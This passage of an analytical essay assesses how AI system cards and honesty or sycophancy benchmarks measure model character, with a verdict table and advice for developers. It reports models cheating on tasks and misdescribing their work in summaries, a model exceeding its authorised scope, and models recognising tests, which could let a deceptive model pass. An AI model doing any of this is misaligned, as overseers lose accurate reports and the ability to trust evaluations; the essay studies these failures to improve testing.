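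Much of the evidence about character comes from an automated behavioural audit, in which an investigator model plays out scenarios with the model under test and a judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deception. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in *Automated Behavioral Audit*, the average score was about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour and 1.03 for compliance with deception, where lower is better. The trends were the same with either of two investigator models, which is evidence that they didn't depend on one investigator's style.

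An average score of 1.03 is hard to interpret without the distribution. It could mean that 3 in 100 transcripts showed slight signs of the behaviour (a score of 2) or that 1 in 300 showed it in an extreme form (a score of 10), with all the others scoring 1. A developer should respond very differently to these two cases, so the share of transcripts above a stated score is more informative than the average.

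Anthropic reports evaluation awareness in that form. The 43 per cent mentioned earlier for Mythos 5.2 is the share of audit transcripts that scored 6 or higher, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour. This is the most important gap in the card, because readers know that the model's choices often involved recognising the test but can't tell whether its scores are too good, too bad or about right.

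Outside tests only partly support the view that Fable 5.2 is a more honest model. peralice ran it on a set of tasks that tempt models to cheat, and found cheating in about 10 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5.5. In some of the flagged attempts, the model described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code, and the difference mattered. These attempts first looked like grading mistakes because the model's account of its work was innocent. peralice tentatively thinks that Fable 5.2 lies and overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5 but avoids recognisable traps more often. A judge that reads only the model's summary would miss this kind of dishonesty, so honesty tests should compare the summary with the work.

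A card can also contain many good results that a deceptive model would have produced too. nostalgebraist raised this problem about the earlier Claude 4 card, asking whether Anthropic would have observed anything different if the model had been deceptive and misaligned. The answer determines how strong the tests are as evidence. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive, and that an honest model would pass the tests 95 per cent of the time. If a deceptive model would pass 20 per cent of the time, a pass lowers that estimate to about 2 per cent. If a deceptive model would pass 90 per cent of the time because it recognises tests, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 9.5 per cent.

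Anthropic sometimes measures opposite faults together. This is valuable for sycophancy, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score on a sycophancy test by being negative about everything. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports markedly less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6 but adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses.

OpenAI made a broader claim when it launched GPT-6 Astra, calling it "our most aligned model". As an example, it cited a test of whether a model stays within its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48 per cent of cases, and Astra did so in none. Zero failures in 100 independent trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. Any estimate also applies only to situations like those in the test.

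Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". It also clarified which tests it had built after training the model, and therefore could not have trained it on. Both additions improve the card, and the first is much more careful than the statement on the product page.

### The verdicts

The table uses four marks. "Met" means the published evidence supports the usual reading of the score on that point. "Partly met" means the evidence is mixed or covers only part of the check. "Not met" means somebody ran the check and the result counts against that reading. "Not reported" means the results discussed above don't include the check, so the evaluation might still pass it. The Claude marks are based on quotations from the Mythos 5.2 card, the summary of the Mythos Preview audit and outside tests.

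| Evaluation | Defined claim | Reliability | Convergent evidence | Discriminant evidence | Resistance to faking | Prediction of behaviour in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASK | Met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not reported |
| SycEval | Partly met | Partly met | Not reported | Not met | Not reported | Not reported |
| ELEPHANT | Partly met | Partly met | Not reported | Not reported | Partly met | Not reported |
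| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 card | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Not reported | Not met | Partly met |
| GPT-6 Astra card | Partly met | Not reported | Partly met | Not reported | Partly met | Partly met |

The Claude card gets its harshest-looking mark, "not met" for faking, partly because Anthropic looked for signs that awareness of a test affected the model's choices and published what it found. Fanous and colleagues get "not reported" because they published no such check, which doesn't make their test harder to game. Counting "not met" as worse than "not reported" would therefore reward evaluators for not checking.

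SycEval fails the standard for discriminant evidence only on its combined score. The regressive rate alone would get "partly met", because it excludes valid corrections and covers only questions the model first answered correctly. But the model may have guessed some of those answers, and a model that gives up a guess is uncertain rather than sycophantic.

MASK meets the standard for definition even though it doesn't measure whether the model intends to mislead. Ren and colleagues state what counts as a lie, how they establish a belief and what they leave out, such as deception by omission, so even readers who disagree with the definition know exactly what the score covers. ELEPHANT's definition of social sycophancy is less complete because it depends on the word "excessive". ELEPHANT compares models with humans but doesn't specify how much is excessive.

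MASK and ELEPHANT both get "partly met" for faking because of their design. Ren and colleagues avoided placeholder names and obviously fictional scenarios, and kept 500 cases private to detect whether models had been trained on the other 1,000. Cheng and colleagues used real people's questions, although models may have seen the public forum posts and their verdicts during training. Neither group reported how often the models suspected they were being tested.

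The two system cards do better than the benchmarks on prediction because developers can observe their models at work. Anthropic describes conduct during pilot use. OpenAI simulated internal coding tasks, and its researchers have checked simulations of this general kind against real use of earlier models. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI is also starting to track the gap between its agent safety tests and production directly. Neither card fully meets the standard, because nobody has shown that a character score in either one predicted how often users later encountered the behaviour.

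### What developers can reasonably leave out

Developers have less time than academic researchers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. A study that collected real conversations with Opus 5.5, had people label them and compared the labels with the model's test scores could easily finish after Fable 5.2 had replaced it.

This justifies publishing some cards before such a study is complete, but the study is still worth doing because most of the work validates the test rather than a particular model. If an audit's honesty scores predicted conduct across the last five models, that would be useful evidence about the sixth, and the developer would need only a smaller study to check that the relationship still held. The developer would have to repeat that check regularly because evaluation awareness is rising.

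Cost is a better excuse for skipping some checks than others. Labelling the sample of 3,800 conversations suggested earlier would take 380 hours per model if three people each spent two minutes on every conversation. A company that trains frontier models can afford this, but a small academic team may not be able to. Other checks take almost no extra work. Developers already have scores for many models on many dimensions, so they could publish the correlations between those scores without running another test. They could also give the number of prompts and a margin of error for every result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, for example, says that a small drop on election integrity was within the margin of error.

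Developers can also argue that many of their tests exist to find failures rather than to rank models. A test for that purpose doesn't need to be representative or even very reliable. If an investigator model finds one conversation in which a model lies about deleting a file, and a person confirms it, the developer has learned something important whatever the average score was. Adversarial prompts are especially useful because they expose in hours failures that might take months to appear in ordinary use.

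The argument no longer holds once the developer uses the same results to compare models. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on tests that somebody built, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests. Prompts that made the old model fail may make the new one look safer than it is, since the developer chose them for the old model's weaknesses and may have trained the new model to fix them.

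| Use of the score | What developers can leave out | What they still need |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures to fix | Representative prompts, discriminant evidence and prediction of real use | Confirmation that each failure is real |
| Checking whether a new version has improved | Accurate rates for real use | The same prompts and judge for both versions, a margin of error, and some prompts that nobody used in training |
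| Deciding whether to release a model | A full matrix of traits and methods | A limit set in advance, realistic tests, an estimate of the effect of evaluation awareness, and monitoring after release |
| Telling the public that a model is honest | None of the six checks | Evidence on all six, or a narrower claim |

Current practice is most open to criticism on the third row. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from Mythos 5.2's misalignment is low, and thinks the company's risk decisions are usually good, but also describes them as a matter of "vibes", with the company gathering a lot of data and then making a judgement. Expert judgement may be the best method available while the science is young, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body, calls the measurement of AI safety relatively immature. A developer could still write down beforehand which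 results would delay a release, since that requires no new science.

The companies ask outsiders to meet many of these standards. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for a $5 million grant programme, Anthropic asks outside researchers for "a clearly defined construct", the evidence behind it and any gaps in that evidence. It also asks them to count excessive refusal as a failure, as well as harm. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways for outsiders to design valid tests. Applying the same requirements to a system card's honesty score would be demanding but not unfair.

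Bean and colleagues turned their recommendations into a checklist. As an easy first step, they propose that developers publish their answers in an appendix and explain any item they skipped. For a sycophancy score, one entry might read: "We did not compare this score with real conversations, because the model has not been released. We will do so within three months." Readers would then know whether a missing check was impossible, too expensive or forgotten.
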